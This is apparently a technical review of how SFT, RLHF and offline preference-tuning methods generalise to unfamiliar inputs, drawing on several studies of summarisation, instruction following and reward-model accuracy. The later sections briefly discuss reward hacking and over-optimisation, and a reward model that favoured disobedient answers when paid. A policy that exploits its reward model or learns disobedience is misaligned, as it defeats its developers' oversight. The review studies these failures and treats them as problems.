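Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of pretrained models from Meta, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. All the inputs were Reddit posts, which they split by length, topic and sentiment. For the topic split, they trained on the relationships forum, which supplies about 60 per cent of the posts. For the sentiment split, they trained on the more negative posts and tested on the more positive ones.

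In place of GPT-4, the judge was another reward model, trained on human preferences from the whole dataset. (Kirk and colleagues describe it as a LLaMA model in one place and an OPT model in another.)

At the largest size, best-of-N (with N = 64) scored highest on the OOD half of all three splits, followed by RLHF and then SFT. RLHF scored higher than best-of-64 at the middle sizes, but lower in models with more than 2.7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues also report the same order for generalisation when they averaged over the splits. Larger models had smaller gaps, and the trend was clearer for RLHF than for SFT.

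These results add support for the claim that RLHF scores higher on new inputs, because they come from a different family of models and cover several changes of input. They are weaker evidence about how much performance each method loses on new inputs. The SFT models lost little performance on the topic and sentiment splits, so RLHF had little room to show an advantage in robustness there.

The judge probably favoured RLHF and best-of-N too, because it was trained on many of the same human comparisons as the reward models those methods used. Their outputs were therefore optimised for a standard close to the judge's, while SFT's were not. However, because of training costs, Kirk and colleagues sometimes tried only one learning rate for the largest RLHF models, compared with three for every SFT model, which may have weakened RLHF's results.

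The three smallest OPT reward models hardly worked. They picked the preferred summary 48.2, 49.8 and 53.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. RLHF with such a reward model is close to training on noise. The gaps may shrink in larger RLHF models partly because the reward model starts to work, so it is risky to extrapolate the trend to today's much larger models.

### People and GPT-4 disagreed about SFT's news summaries

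Kirk and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of summaries in two ways. First, they gave it pairs of summaries that human labellers had already compared. Its choice matched theirs 71.7 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5 per cent for news articles, about as often as labellers agree with each other.

Then they checked GPT-4 on the models' own summaries. They took 25 inputs from each summarisation test set, and two people compared each model's summary with the reference. The last column below is Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), calculated here from the other three columns.

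| Summaries | GPT-4 win rate | Human win rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Reddit | 0.40 | 0.48 | 69% | 0.38 |
| SFT, Reddit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 72% | 0.42 |
| RLHF, news | 0.24 | 0.30 | 74% | 0.34 |
| SFT, news | 0.08 | 0.30 | 72% | 0.16 |

On news articles, people gave RLHF and SFT the same win rate, 0.30, while GPT-4 gave RLHF a win rate three times that of SFT. The human and GPT-4 ratings also differed on which method's win rate fell more between Reddit and news. In GPT-4's ratings, RLHF fell 16 points and SFT fell 32. In the human ratings, RLHF fell 18 points and SFT only 10.

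Kirk and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and people as good for all four sets of summaries. For SFT's news summaries, though, the 72 per cent agreement is only slightly higher than chance would produce. GPT-4 chose the reference 92 per cent of the time and people chose it 70 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed on about 67 per cent of cases even if their choices were unrelated.

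Twenty-five articles are too few to support a strong conclusion. GPT-4's two win rates on news represent only 6 and 2 winning summaries, and the human rates come from 50 judgements each, so their margin of error is at least 13 points either way. People also preferred RLHF's news summaries to SFT's in the ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected, which covered different pretrained models. The human check therefore doesn't overturn the finding that RLHF summarises news better, but it suggests that GPT-4 may have underrated SFT's news summaries. If so, the main experiment exaggerated how much SFT's performance fell from Reddit to news, and SFT may have lost less than RLHF.

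Kirk and colleagues did no human check of this kind for instruction following. They relied on earlier work that had compared AlpacaEval's automatic judge with people, but that work did not cover Sequential Instructions, which Kirk and colleagues had created themselves.

### RLHF saw instructions that SFT did not

In the instruction-following experiments, RLHF had far more varied training data. Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 instructions as follows:

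| Instructions | Used for |
|---|---|
| 10,000 with example answers | SFT |
| 10,000 with preference pairs | Training the reward model |
| 20,000 without answers | PPO |
| 2,000 | Tuning and development |

SFT used 10,000 instructions. RLHF started from the resulting SFT model and trained it on another 20,000 instructions, using rewards from a model trained on 10,000 more. In total, RLHF used 40,000 instructions, four times as many as SFT alone.

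The reinforcement learning stage of the summarisation experiments did not have this imbalance, because it used the same Reddit posts as SFT, without their summaries. RLHF's gap was no better than SFT's in this task, where both methods trained on the same inputs, but it was better on one test in the task where RLHF trained on many more. With only two tasks this could easily be a coincidence, but it makes it harder to attribute the better result to RLHF itself rather than to the extra inputs.

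A result from Dubois and colleagues suggests that extra instructions do not explain all of the PPO model's advantage. They also evaluated a LLaMA 7B model trained with SFT on all 52,000 instructions, including 10,000 that they had otherwise set aside. Human judges preferred its answers to the reference 40.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.3 per cent for SFT on 10,000. With simulated judges, the figures were 39.2 per cent for the full set and 36.7 per cent for the 10,000. Five times as many examples of the same kind therefore made little difference, and both SFT models trailed the PPO model by a wide margin.

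Those figures come from the AlpacaEval instructions, where the gaps were already similar. Kirk and colleagues did not include the 52,000-example SFT model's results on Sequential Instructions in their comparison. Running the model on that test would have been an easy way to find out whether broader training data also narrows the gap there.

### Does the advantage grow with the shift?

The paper's abstract states that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger". Kirk and colleagues are more careful when they present the instruction-following results, writing that RLHF "may" generalise better for larger shifts. In their discussion, they call the results "mixed" on measures that take in-distribution performance into account, and say that RLHF did about as well as SFT or slightly worse on the less difficult shifts. This is hard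 to reconcile with their earlier argument that the 3.5-point rise on AlpacaEval shows RLHF generalising better even on less difficult shifts.

The evidence for a trend comes from the instruction-following tests. RLHF's gap was about the same as SFT's on AlpacaEval and clearly smaller on Sequential Instructions, so its lead over SFT was larger on the test that Kirk and colleagues consider harder. This fits the claim, but the comparison covers only two OOD tests, one SFT model and one RLHF model.

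The summarisation result does not fit a general pattern in which RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift. Kirk and colleagues call the move from Reddit posts to news articles a difficult shift, and all the models performed much worse after it, yet RLHF's advantage did not grow.

The news test may have been too hard to reveal the trend. In the small check, GPT-4 preferred SFT's news summary to the reference in only 2 cases out of 25, so SFT's score could hardly have fallen further. Length may be part of the reason. The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues obtained from their Reddit-trained models were about half as long as the news references or shorter, so they avoided comparing the two directly. If GPT-4 marked every Reddit-trained model down for brevity, the test could hide a real difference in robustness. This weakens the news result as evidence against the trend without making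 it evidence for the trend.

It is also unclear whether Sequential Instructions is the larger shift. Kirk and colleagues did not measure how far either test was from the training data, and ranking the tests by how far SFT's score fell would be circular. Prompts with several steps differ in structure from most of the training instructions. But they are closer in origin to the training data than much of AlpacaEval is, because a language model generated them with an adapted version of the procedure used for the training data. Ranking the tests by origin could therefore make AlpacaEval the larger shift and reverse the trend.

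RLHF's result on Sequential Instructions may also be partly due to the model's tendency to write longer answers. On the AlpacaEval instructions, Dubois and colleagues found that the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters and the PPO model's 637. (They give the second figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so they presumably meant characters.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each one.

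One Sequential Instructions prompt asks for the contents of a first aid kit "along with description on why each item is important". A model that explains every item by default will do well on such a prompt, while one that answers in a single sentence will probably leave something out. RLHF's advantage here could be real and useful without showing that it handles unfamiliar inputs better in general, because the advantage might disappear on equally unfamiliar prompts that call for short answers. GPT-4 may also have favoured longer answers simply for their length, and Kirk and colleagues did not adjust their win rates for length.

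They suggest the trend could explain why chatbots trained with RLHF do so well with the public, whose requests are often unlike anything in the training data. But RLHF's higher score on unfamiliar requests would be enough to explain that, even if its lead were the same size on familiar ones.

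## Does the finding hold for newer models and other preference-tuning methods?

Kirk and colleagues used older pretrained models and a single reinforcement learning algorithm. In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues tested five preference-tuning methods on two newer models. When the inputs changed, reinforcement learning lost less performance than SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, by a wide margin on news summaries, but it lost more than SFT on OLMo-3-7B.

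### Two models, six methods and three shifts

In most runs, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with SFT and then applied PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, and both count as RLHF here because their reward model learned from preference pairs. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of answers.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs, only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. It computes

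$$s = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right),$$

where $z_0$ is the model's average KL divergence from its starting point. The loss is $1-\sigma(s)$ for a desirable answer and $1-\sigma(-s)$ for an undesirable one. Training therefore raises the probability of desirable answers by more than the model's general drift, and lowers that of undesirable ones.

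ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \log\left(1 + \frac{o_l}{o_w}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the odds, $p/(1-p)$, that the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers. The second term shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Karouzos and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the SFT term carries most of the weight.

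Their first shift is from Reddit posts to news articles, which are more than twice as long on average. The second, which they call a near shift, is from an engineering forum to a cookery forum. The third is from requests for help with cybercrime to requests involving violence or physical harm.

For summaries and forum questions, the score is a win rate against a human-written answer, judged by GPT-5-nano. The judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but agreement between people was weak, with a chance-corrected score (Cohen's kappa) of only 0.25 on engineering questions and 0.30 on cookery. The researchers checked the judge only on forum questions, but the largest differences between methods appeared in news summaries, where Kirk and colleagues' small human check had already cast doubt on GPT-4's low ratings of SFT.

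### News summaries with Llama

These are the Llama win rates when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data:

| Method | Reddit (ID) | News (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
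| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 |

PPO beat SFT on news by almost 24 points and has a negative gap, meaning it did better on news than on Reddit. The gap is negative partly because PPO got worse on Reddit. It started from the SFT model, which had been trained on Reddit posts, and finished 15 points worse than that model at summarising them, slightly below the pretrained model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the negative gap partly to forgetting caused by PPO's unstable training, rather than to a general skill at summarising.

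PPO's gap is 38.9 points lower than SFT's. Of that difference, 23.6 points come from better news scores and 15.3 from worse Reddit scores, so forgetting inflates PPO's apparent robustness but doesn't fully explain it. If PPO had kept SFT's Reddit score, its gap would have been about zero, still far smaller than SFT's.

GRPO gives clearer evidence. It scored 3 points higher than SFT on Reddit (in-distribution) and nearly 23 points higher on news (out-of-distribution), so its score dropped less between Reddit and news.

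### Do on-policy methods generalise better than offline ones?

DPO and KTO gained the most on Reddit and had gaps of 30 points or more between Reddit and news. ORPO hardly differed from SFT, as one might expect from its loss. Applying DPO directly to the pretrained model, without SFT, widened the gap to 47 points (85.2 on Reddit, 38.3 on news).

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training signal. An offline method trains repeatedly on the same Reddit preferences, so each step reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred summaries, including features peculiar to Reddit. In PPO and GRPO, the answers change as the model changes, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

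The news scores support this account less well. DPO scored 58.1 on news, within a point of GRPO, and beat GRPO by 27 points on Reddit. DPO's large gap therefore reflects an exceptionally high in-distribution score on Reddit rather than poor news summaries. A developer choosing between these two Llama models would have little reason to prefer GRPO on win rates alone.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times higher for DPO and ORPO than for PPO and GRPO. This may have contributed to DPO's specialisation in Reddit, although KTO had a slightly lower learning rate than PPO and still showed a gap of 30 points.

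The OLMo results do not fit well with the idea that offline training is inherently brittle. After training on Reddit data, ORPO, an offline method, produced OLMo's best summaries on both tests, scoring 67.3 on Reddit and 54.0 on news, against 51.1 and 42.8 for GRPO. DPO and KTO had gaps of only −1.0 and 1.2 points between the two tests, but this was because neither had learned much. Both scored about 41 on Reddit, below SFT's 43.

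### The advantage in robustness disappears on OLMo

The next table shows the lead of PPO and GRPO over SFT, in points, when all training used only source data (Reddit posts or engineering questions). A positive change means that reinforcement learning lost less than SFT under the shift.

| Model and task | Method | Lead, ID | Lead, OOD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, summaries | PPO | −15.3 | +23.6 | +38.9 |
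| Llama, summaries | GRPO | +3.0 | +22.7 | +19.7 |
| Llama, questions | PPO | −5.6 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| Llama, questions | GRPO | −5.9 | +1.9 | +7.8 |
| OLMo, summaries | PPO | +5.1 | +2.7 | −2.5 |
| OLMo, summaries | GRPO | +8.0 | +3.8 | −4.3 |
| OLMo, questions | PPO | −0.3 | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| OLMo, questions | GRPO | +0.2 | −6.1 | −6.2 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher than SFT on new inputs in five of the eight rows. Its generalisation gap was smaller than SFT's in every Llama row and larger in every OLMo row. The evidence is also mixed on whether its advantage grows with the size of the distribution shift. On Llama, its lead over SFT grew more between Reddit and news than between the two forums, which fits the claim, but on OLMo the lead shrank in both cases.

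The shift made little difference to any method on the forum data, and most of that difference seems to come from pretraining. Pretrained Llama already scored 6.8 points higher on cookery than on engineering. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that exploration helps on-policy methods generalise across near shifts, citing GRPO's negative gaps on Llama. But after training on engineering data, GRPO scored 54.9 on engineering and 62.0 on cookery, almost the same as the pretrained model's 54.6 and 61.4. OLMo likewise returned to within a point of its pretrained scores after either PPO or GRPO, losing the 7 points that SFT had added on cookery.

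This result is odd because the models supposedly began reinforcement learning where SFT ended. Reinforcement learning may have undone the SFT, or something may have gone wrong in passing the SFT model to the next stage. Either way, the forum results are poor evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a more general skill.

### Data from the new domain mattered more than the method

Karouzos and colleagues also asked what a developer could do with examples from the new domain but no human preferences for it. Their most effective approach was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model supplies the missing training data. For news, it works as follows:

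1. Take a news article and its existing summary, written by a person.
2. Ask the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write three summaries of the article.
3. Treat each of the teacher's summaries as the preferred answer and the person's as the rejected one. Nobody compares them at this point.
4. For SFT, train the smaller model to reproduce the teacher's summaries. For DPO and ORPO, train on the pairs, and for KTO, split the pairs into desirable and undesirable answers.
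5. For PPO and GRPO, train a reward model on the pairs, then use it to score the smaller model's own summaries of news articles.

In the pseudo-labelled runs, both the SFT stage and any later preference training used the teacher's data. In the other runs below, the preference data came from Reddit. These are Llama's win rates on news:

| Data for SFT | SFT alone | Then PPO | Then GRPO | Then DPO |
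|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 36.07 | 59.69 | 58.78 | 58.09 |
| Reddit and news | 57.31 | 58.10 | 60.74 | 68.50 |
| News | 54.90 | 60.14 | 63.09 | 56.82 |
| Teacher's news summaries | 83.37 | 61.42 | 80.19 | 78.50 |

SFT on the teacher's summaries scored 83.37, the highest figure for Llama on news in the main comparison. It beat the Reddit-only PPO model by almost 24 points, the same margin by which that model had beaten Reddit-only SFT. PPO lowered the pseudo-labelled model's score by 22 points on news and 24 points on Reddit, which is further evidence of problems with the PPO training.

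When the SFT data included both Reddit data and ordinary news summaries, most of PPO's lead disappeared, and PPO added less than a point on either test. Developers may therefore be able to get much of the benefit attributed to PPO in the Reddit-only comparison by adding news summaries to the SFT data.

The order of training matters too. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit scored 56.4 on news, while the opposite order scored 35.2. Surprisingly, finishing with news gave worse news summaries, and the 21-point difference is nearly as large as PPO's advantage over SFT in the Reddit-only runs. The published scores have no margins of error, so it is hard to know how much they would change if the researchers repeated the training.

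A stronger teacher might improve the results even without training data from the new domain. To separate the teacher's effect from the domain's, the researchers had the same teacher summarise Reddit posts instead. SFT on those summaries scored 44.2 on news, 8 points more than SFT on the original Reddit summaries. Training on the teacher's news summaries added another 39 points. For DPO, the corresponding gains were about 5 and 16 points. The amount of pseudo-labelled news data mattered much less, as SFT scored 83.7 with a tenth of it, slightly more than with all of it.

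This is good evidence that the domain of the data matters, but the score of 83.37 exaggerates how well the model learned to write news summaries. GPT-5-nano, which compared the trained model's summaries with human-written ones, had preferred the teacher's summaries to human-written ones in 96.5 per cent of a sample of 200 pairs. A model that closely imitated the teacher would therefore score very well, even if the judge preferred the teacher's summaries partly for their general style. Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more alike.

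These runs also confirm that the news test is harder than the Reddit one. SFT on human-written news summaries scored 66.2 on Reddit but only 54.9 on news, even though news was now in-distribution.

### From refusing cybercrime to refusing violence

The safety score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's automatic moderation tool does not flag as unsafe. An irrelevant answer can pass, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model refused well. The pretrained models scored below 50 on both kinds of request.

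SFT on cybercrime data left scores of 39 to 42 on violence, little better than pretrained Llama's 33 and worse than pretrained OLMo's 48. Reinforcement learning didn't do much better. These are some of the OLMo results, with training on cybercrime data except where noted:

| OLMo model | Cybercrime (ID) | Violence (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 35.9 | 48.2 |
| SFT on both domains, then PPO | 36.6 | 49.5 |
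| SFT, then GRPO | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| SFT, then KTO | 65.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO without SFT | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| KTO without SFT | 74.5 | 76.5 |

PPO stayed close to the pretrained model. Its negative gap of about 13 points existed before fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence that PPO transferred safe behaviour from cybercrime to violence. On Llama, two PPO models scored about 40 on cybercrime, again close to the pretrained model's 38. But they scored 44 on violence, an improvement of 11 points. GRPO scored 43.9 and 39.5 on the same base model.

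KTO, an offline method, transferred much better. On Llama, it scored 70.5 on violence when applied directly, but 35.5 after SFT on cybercrime data. On-policy training may help with summarisation, but it did not make PPO or GRPO the best choice here.

The teacher's answers again made the biggest difference. Every pseudo-labelled Llama model except the PPO one scored above 95 on violence and above 99 on cybercrime. The teacher had answered only violent requests, so safe behaviour transferred from violence to cybercrime. On OLMo, SFT on the teacher's answers reached 99.8 on cybercrime and 95.6 on violence, but adding DPO reduced those scores to 74.5 and 63.1. Preference training can evidently remove safe behaviour that SFT has taught.

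### A second comparison on the original instruction tests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, compared best-of-16, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, starting from the AlpacaFarm SFT model. It used LLaMA 7B and the same instruction-following tests as Kirk and colleagues, but had Llama-3.1-70B judge several qualities separately instead of reporting a single win rate. The factuality score, which covers accuracy and completeness, is the share of answers judged at least as good as a reference.

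The table shows the points of factuality lost from ID to each OOD test, followed by the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. All results use the lower of two randomness settings.

| Method | Loss, AlpacaEval | Loss, Sequential Instructions | Harmful requests answered, ID | BeaverTails (OOD) | DataAdvisor (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.1 | 0.3 | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
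| Best-of-16 | 14.7 | −0.8 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| PPO | 17.3 | 1.7 | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 14.6 | −1.6 | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 12.5 | −5.6 | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 16.0 | 3.1 | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

Janiak and colleagues write that SFT generalised worst on factuality, in line with the earlier study. Their results don't support that claim for PPO, whose performance dropped slightly more than SFT's on both tests. The difference could be chance, since each gap has a margin of error of up to 5 points with test sets of this size. But the results show no sign of PPO's advantage on Sequential Instructions, the one test where Kirk and colleagues found a clearly smaller gap for PPO than for SFT.

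Answer length may help explain the discrepancy. The PPO model in the earlier study wrote much longer answers than the SFT model. Janiak and colleagues trained their own PPO model with additional safety data and did not see this tendency. They also judged factuality separately from conciseness, so an answer had less chance of winning just by looking thorough. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies also used different judges and training data.

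PPO does far better than SFT on harmful requests, but the comparison is unfair because the SFT model had seen only ordinary instructions, while the preference-trained models also learned from about 10,800 safety examples. Comparing the four preference-tuning methods with each other is fairer, since they all trained on the same combined data. On the OOD tests, PPO and DPO answered far fewer harmful requests than KTO and ORPO did, so whether a method is on-policy or offline again does not predict the ranking. KTO did worse than DPO here, but it did better when Karouzos and colleagues applied both directly to OLMo.

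Janiak and colleagues also measured how similar each test's prompts were to the SFT prompts by comparing numerical representations of their text. AlpacaEval's prompts were less similar than those in Sequential Instructions, which they describe as more difficult rather than further away in wording. Kirk and colleagues found RLHF's clearest advantage in robustness on Sequential Instructions, the test closer to the training data by this measure. That counts against the claim that the advantage grows with the shift, unless "larger shift" means a harder test rather than less familiar prompts.

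## What happens when the reward model meets unfamiliar inputs?

A reward model can score answers wrongly when either the prompt or the answer is unlike those in its training data. For example, a reward model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts can give the worse of two news summaries the higher score. Unfamiliar answers appear during RLHF itself, even when the prompts are familiar, because the policy (the language model in training) gradually produces answers less like the SFT model's, which people compared to create the reward model's training data.

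New prompts are mainly a problem for best-of-N, which uses the reward model to choose every answer. Suppose the SFT model gives a good answer to some prompt 30 per cent of the time. Sixteen attempts will include at least one good answer 99.7 per cent of the time. Best-of-16 will therefore almost always return a good answer if the reward model ranks good answers above bad ones on this prompt, and a bad answer if it ranks bad ones above good ones.

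After RLHF, the policy answers without the reward model, so its answers to new prompts depend on how well its training carries over to them. If a policy was trained on Reddit posts, the reward model's accuracy on news articles doesn't directly affect how well that policy summarises news. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the reward model lost little accuracy on news, and best-of-16 produced better news summaries than RLHF. The reward model may have generalised to news better than the policy did, although best-of-16 also produced better summaries of Reddit posts.

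A reward model that scores new kinds of answer wrongly harms the policy during training. For example, if it overrates summaries that repeat the post's title, the policy learns to repeat titles, and will probably do the same when summarising news articles.

### The ideal solution and a worked example

The ideal solution $\pi^*$ of the RLHF objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. DPO is also derived from this solution.

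*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators trained with the same objective, compares two outputs by dividing one probability by the other, which removes the rescaling term:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the SFT model gives the good one with probability 0.3 and the bad one with probability 0.7. Their rewards differ by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the exponential multiplies the relative weight of the higher-reward answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the good answer has a weight of $0.3 \times 7.4 = 2.22$ against 0.7 for the bad one, and its probability rises to about 0.76. If the reward model ranks them wrongly, the weights are 0.3 and $0.7 \times 7.4 = 5.17$, and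 the good answer's probability falls to about 0.05.

A smaller $\beta$, which means a weaker KL penalty, raises the stakes:

| $\beta$ | Good answer, if ranked correctly | Good answer, if ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The reward model also needs to be more accurate when the SFT model is already good. If the SFT model gives the good answer with probability 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.5, a correct ranking raises that probability to 0.95 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.24. The reward model must then rank about 65 per cent of such prompts correctly for training to help on average. This assumes that the reward difference is equally large whether the reward model is right or wrong.

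The formula may not describe how a real policy answers prompts outside its training set. It treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answer probabilities for one without affecting the others. In practice, training samples answers to a limited set of prompts and adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so any change in the policy's answers to an unseen prompt is a side effect. The good answer's probability might stay at 0.3 even though the reward model would have ranked the answer correctly, or rise to 0.76 even though the reward model would have ranked it wrongly. Training also usually stops well short of the ideal solution on the prompts it uses.

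### How accurate are reward models on new prompts and answers?

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a small reward model trained partly on English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across the languages.

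| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

The reward model's accuracy falls from 72.3 to 65.7 per cent when the answers are unfamiliar, but by only 2 points when the prompts are. In the worked example with a good SFT model, the larger drop would remove almost all the benefit of training. Some of the drop may come from the translations, which could have blurred the differences that people saw between the summaries.

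The small effect of unfamiliar prompts may not indicate robustness. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted words in the prompts at random, and found that accuracy dropped less than expected even when the prompts were completely random. A reward model that can rank summaries without a readable post is presumably scoring them largely on fluency or style. Such a model would hold up well on new prompts for the same reason, but it would fail to catch a fluent summary of the wrong post.

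In the same experiments, the reward model was overconfident about mildly garbled answers. Its accuracy fell faster than its confidence, which dropped to match only when the answers were badly garbled. This matters for RLHF because a policy drifts from its starting point gradually, so it will produce mildly unfamiliar answers before very unfamiliar ones.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested many more kinds of shift in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They fine-tuned reward models to choose which of two answers better follows an instruction, and tested them across 69 pairs of training and test sets. Their main model, based on LLaMA-30B, did surprisingly well on some shifts that seem very large. For example, after training only on Python programming, it chose the better answer to US history questions 84 per cent of the time.

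The reward model did much worse on tests designed to expose particular mistakes. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across all the shifts, its accuracy averaged 66 per cent, but it agreed 70 per cent of the time with a simple rule that chooses whichever answer is more predictable to the pretrained model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may pick up on features common in internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable tone, but they found only weak evidence for this.

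One benchmark collects 15 of the hardest shifts. Even the best of seven training methods scored close to or below chance on six of these shifts. The researchers chose shifts that standard fine-tuning handled badly, so the result doesn't estimate how often reward models fail in general. But it does show that a shift's apparent size is a poor guide to the damage. Going from Python to history looks like a bigger change than adding an offer of money to an ordinary instruction, yet it does less damage. This also complicates the claim that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift.

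Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a reward model is safe to train against. Clymer and colleagues point out that a policy may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so the reward model has to generalise well in the worst case. If it reliably overrates one kind of bad answer, its accuracy on a fixed test might barely change, but that kind of answer could still come to dominate the policy's output.

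These older reward models were weak by current standards, but newer ones still have trouble using the prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 tasks. Each task has four answers in different styles, plus prompts written to suit each answer, so a reward model has to use the prompt to identify the better answer. For example, a prompt asking for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while one asking how to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop suits a long, casual answer.

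On *RMGAP*, which measures how well reward models adapt to a stated preference, the best accuracy on pairs of answers was 70 per cent. The best accuracy at picking the right answer from all four was 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Best-of-N sampling requires this harder kind of choice, usually among more than four answers. *RMGAP* doesn't compare training data with a new source, so its scores are not evidence that accuracy drops under distribution shift. They do suggest that reward models remain unreliable when different prompts call for different kinds of answer, as unfamiliar requests often will.

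### Explicit reward models and DPO's implicit one

DPO trains no separate reward model, but its loss treats $\beta \log\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ as each answer's reward, so an answer scores highly if DPO has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and call the separate one used in RLHF explicit. If explicit reward models generalise better, RLHF could have an advantage over DPO, though not necessarily over SFT.

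Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments on in-distribution data, about what chance would produce, and in more than 90 per cent on data from other sources. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by an average of 3 points across five out-of-distribution settings, and by at most 7.

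Each kind of reward model then labelled new answers for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the model trained on the explicit reward model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 13.9 per cent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.1 per cent for the model trained on the implicit one's. The difference in ranking accuracy therefore seems to affect the quality of the answers, at least for this 2-billion-parameter model.

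A later study found that the result depends on the kind of shift. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on general chat, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (ID) | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
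| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit reward model is better than the implicit one on chat, whether or not the wording has changed, but worse on mathematics and code. The implicit model learned its preferences from chat, so its rise of 7 points on mathematics and code probably reflects easier pairs or knowledge from earlier training. A reward model that ranks mathematics answers accurately may still not help a policy learn to solve the problems.

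Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models are less robust to changes in wording. Their chat results support a weaker claim, because the explicit model scored higher but lost 8.7 points when the wording changed, while the implicit one lost only 4.4. The reward models they trained on mathematics provide stronger support. Both kinds scored about 97 per cent on in-distribution data, but on mathematics answers from another dataset, the explicit models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit ones 51.5, barely better than guessing. On chat and code, both kinds of model trained on mathematics were close to guessing.

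The researchers attribute this difference to how each kind of reward is calculated. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward model adds up the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "I agree" may not raise the probability of "Yes, that's right", and can lower it. In a simple test, both reward models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit model was still right every time, while the implicit model was right only about 2 per cent of the time.

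### Over-optimisation and the KL penalty

If RLHF continues for long enough, the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers' real quality stalls and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Stiennon and colleagues saw it in model-written summaries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in later experiments the gap between score and quality grew predictably as optimisation got stronger. DPO and related methods deteriorate similarly, even though they have no separate reward model.

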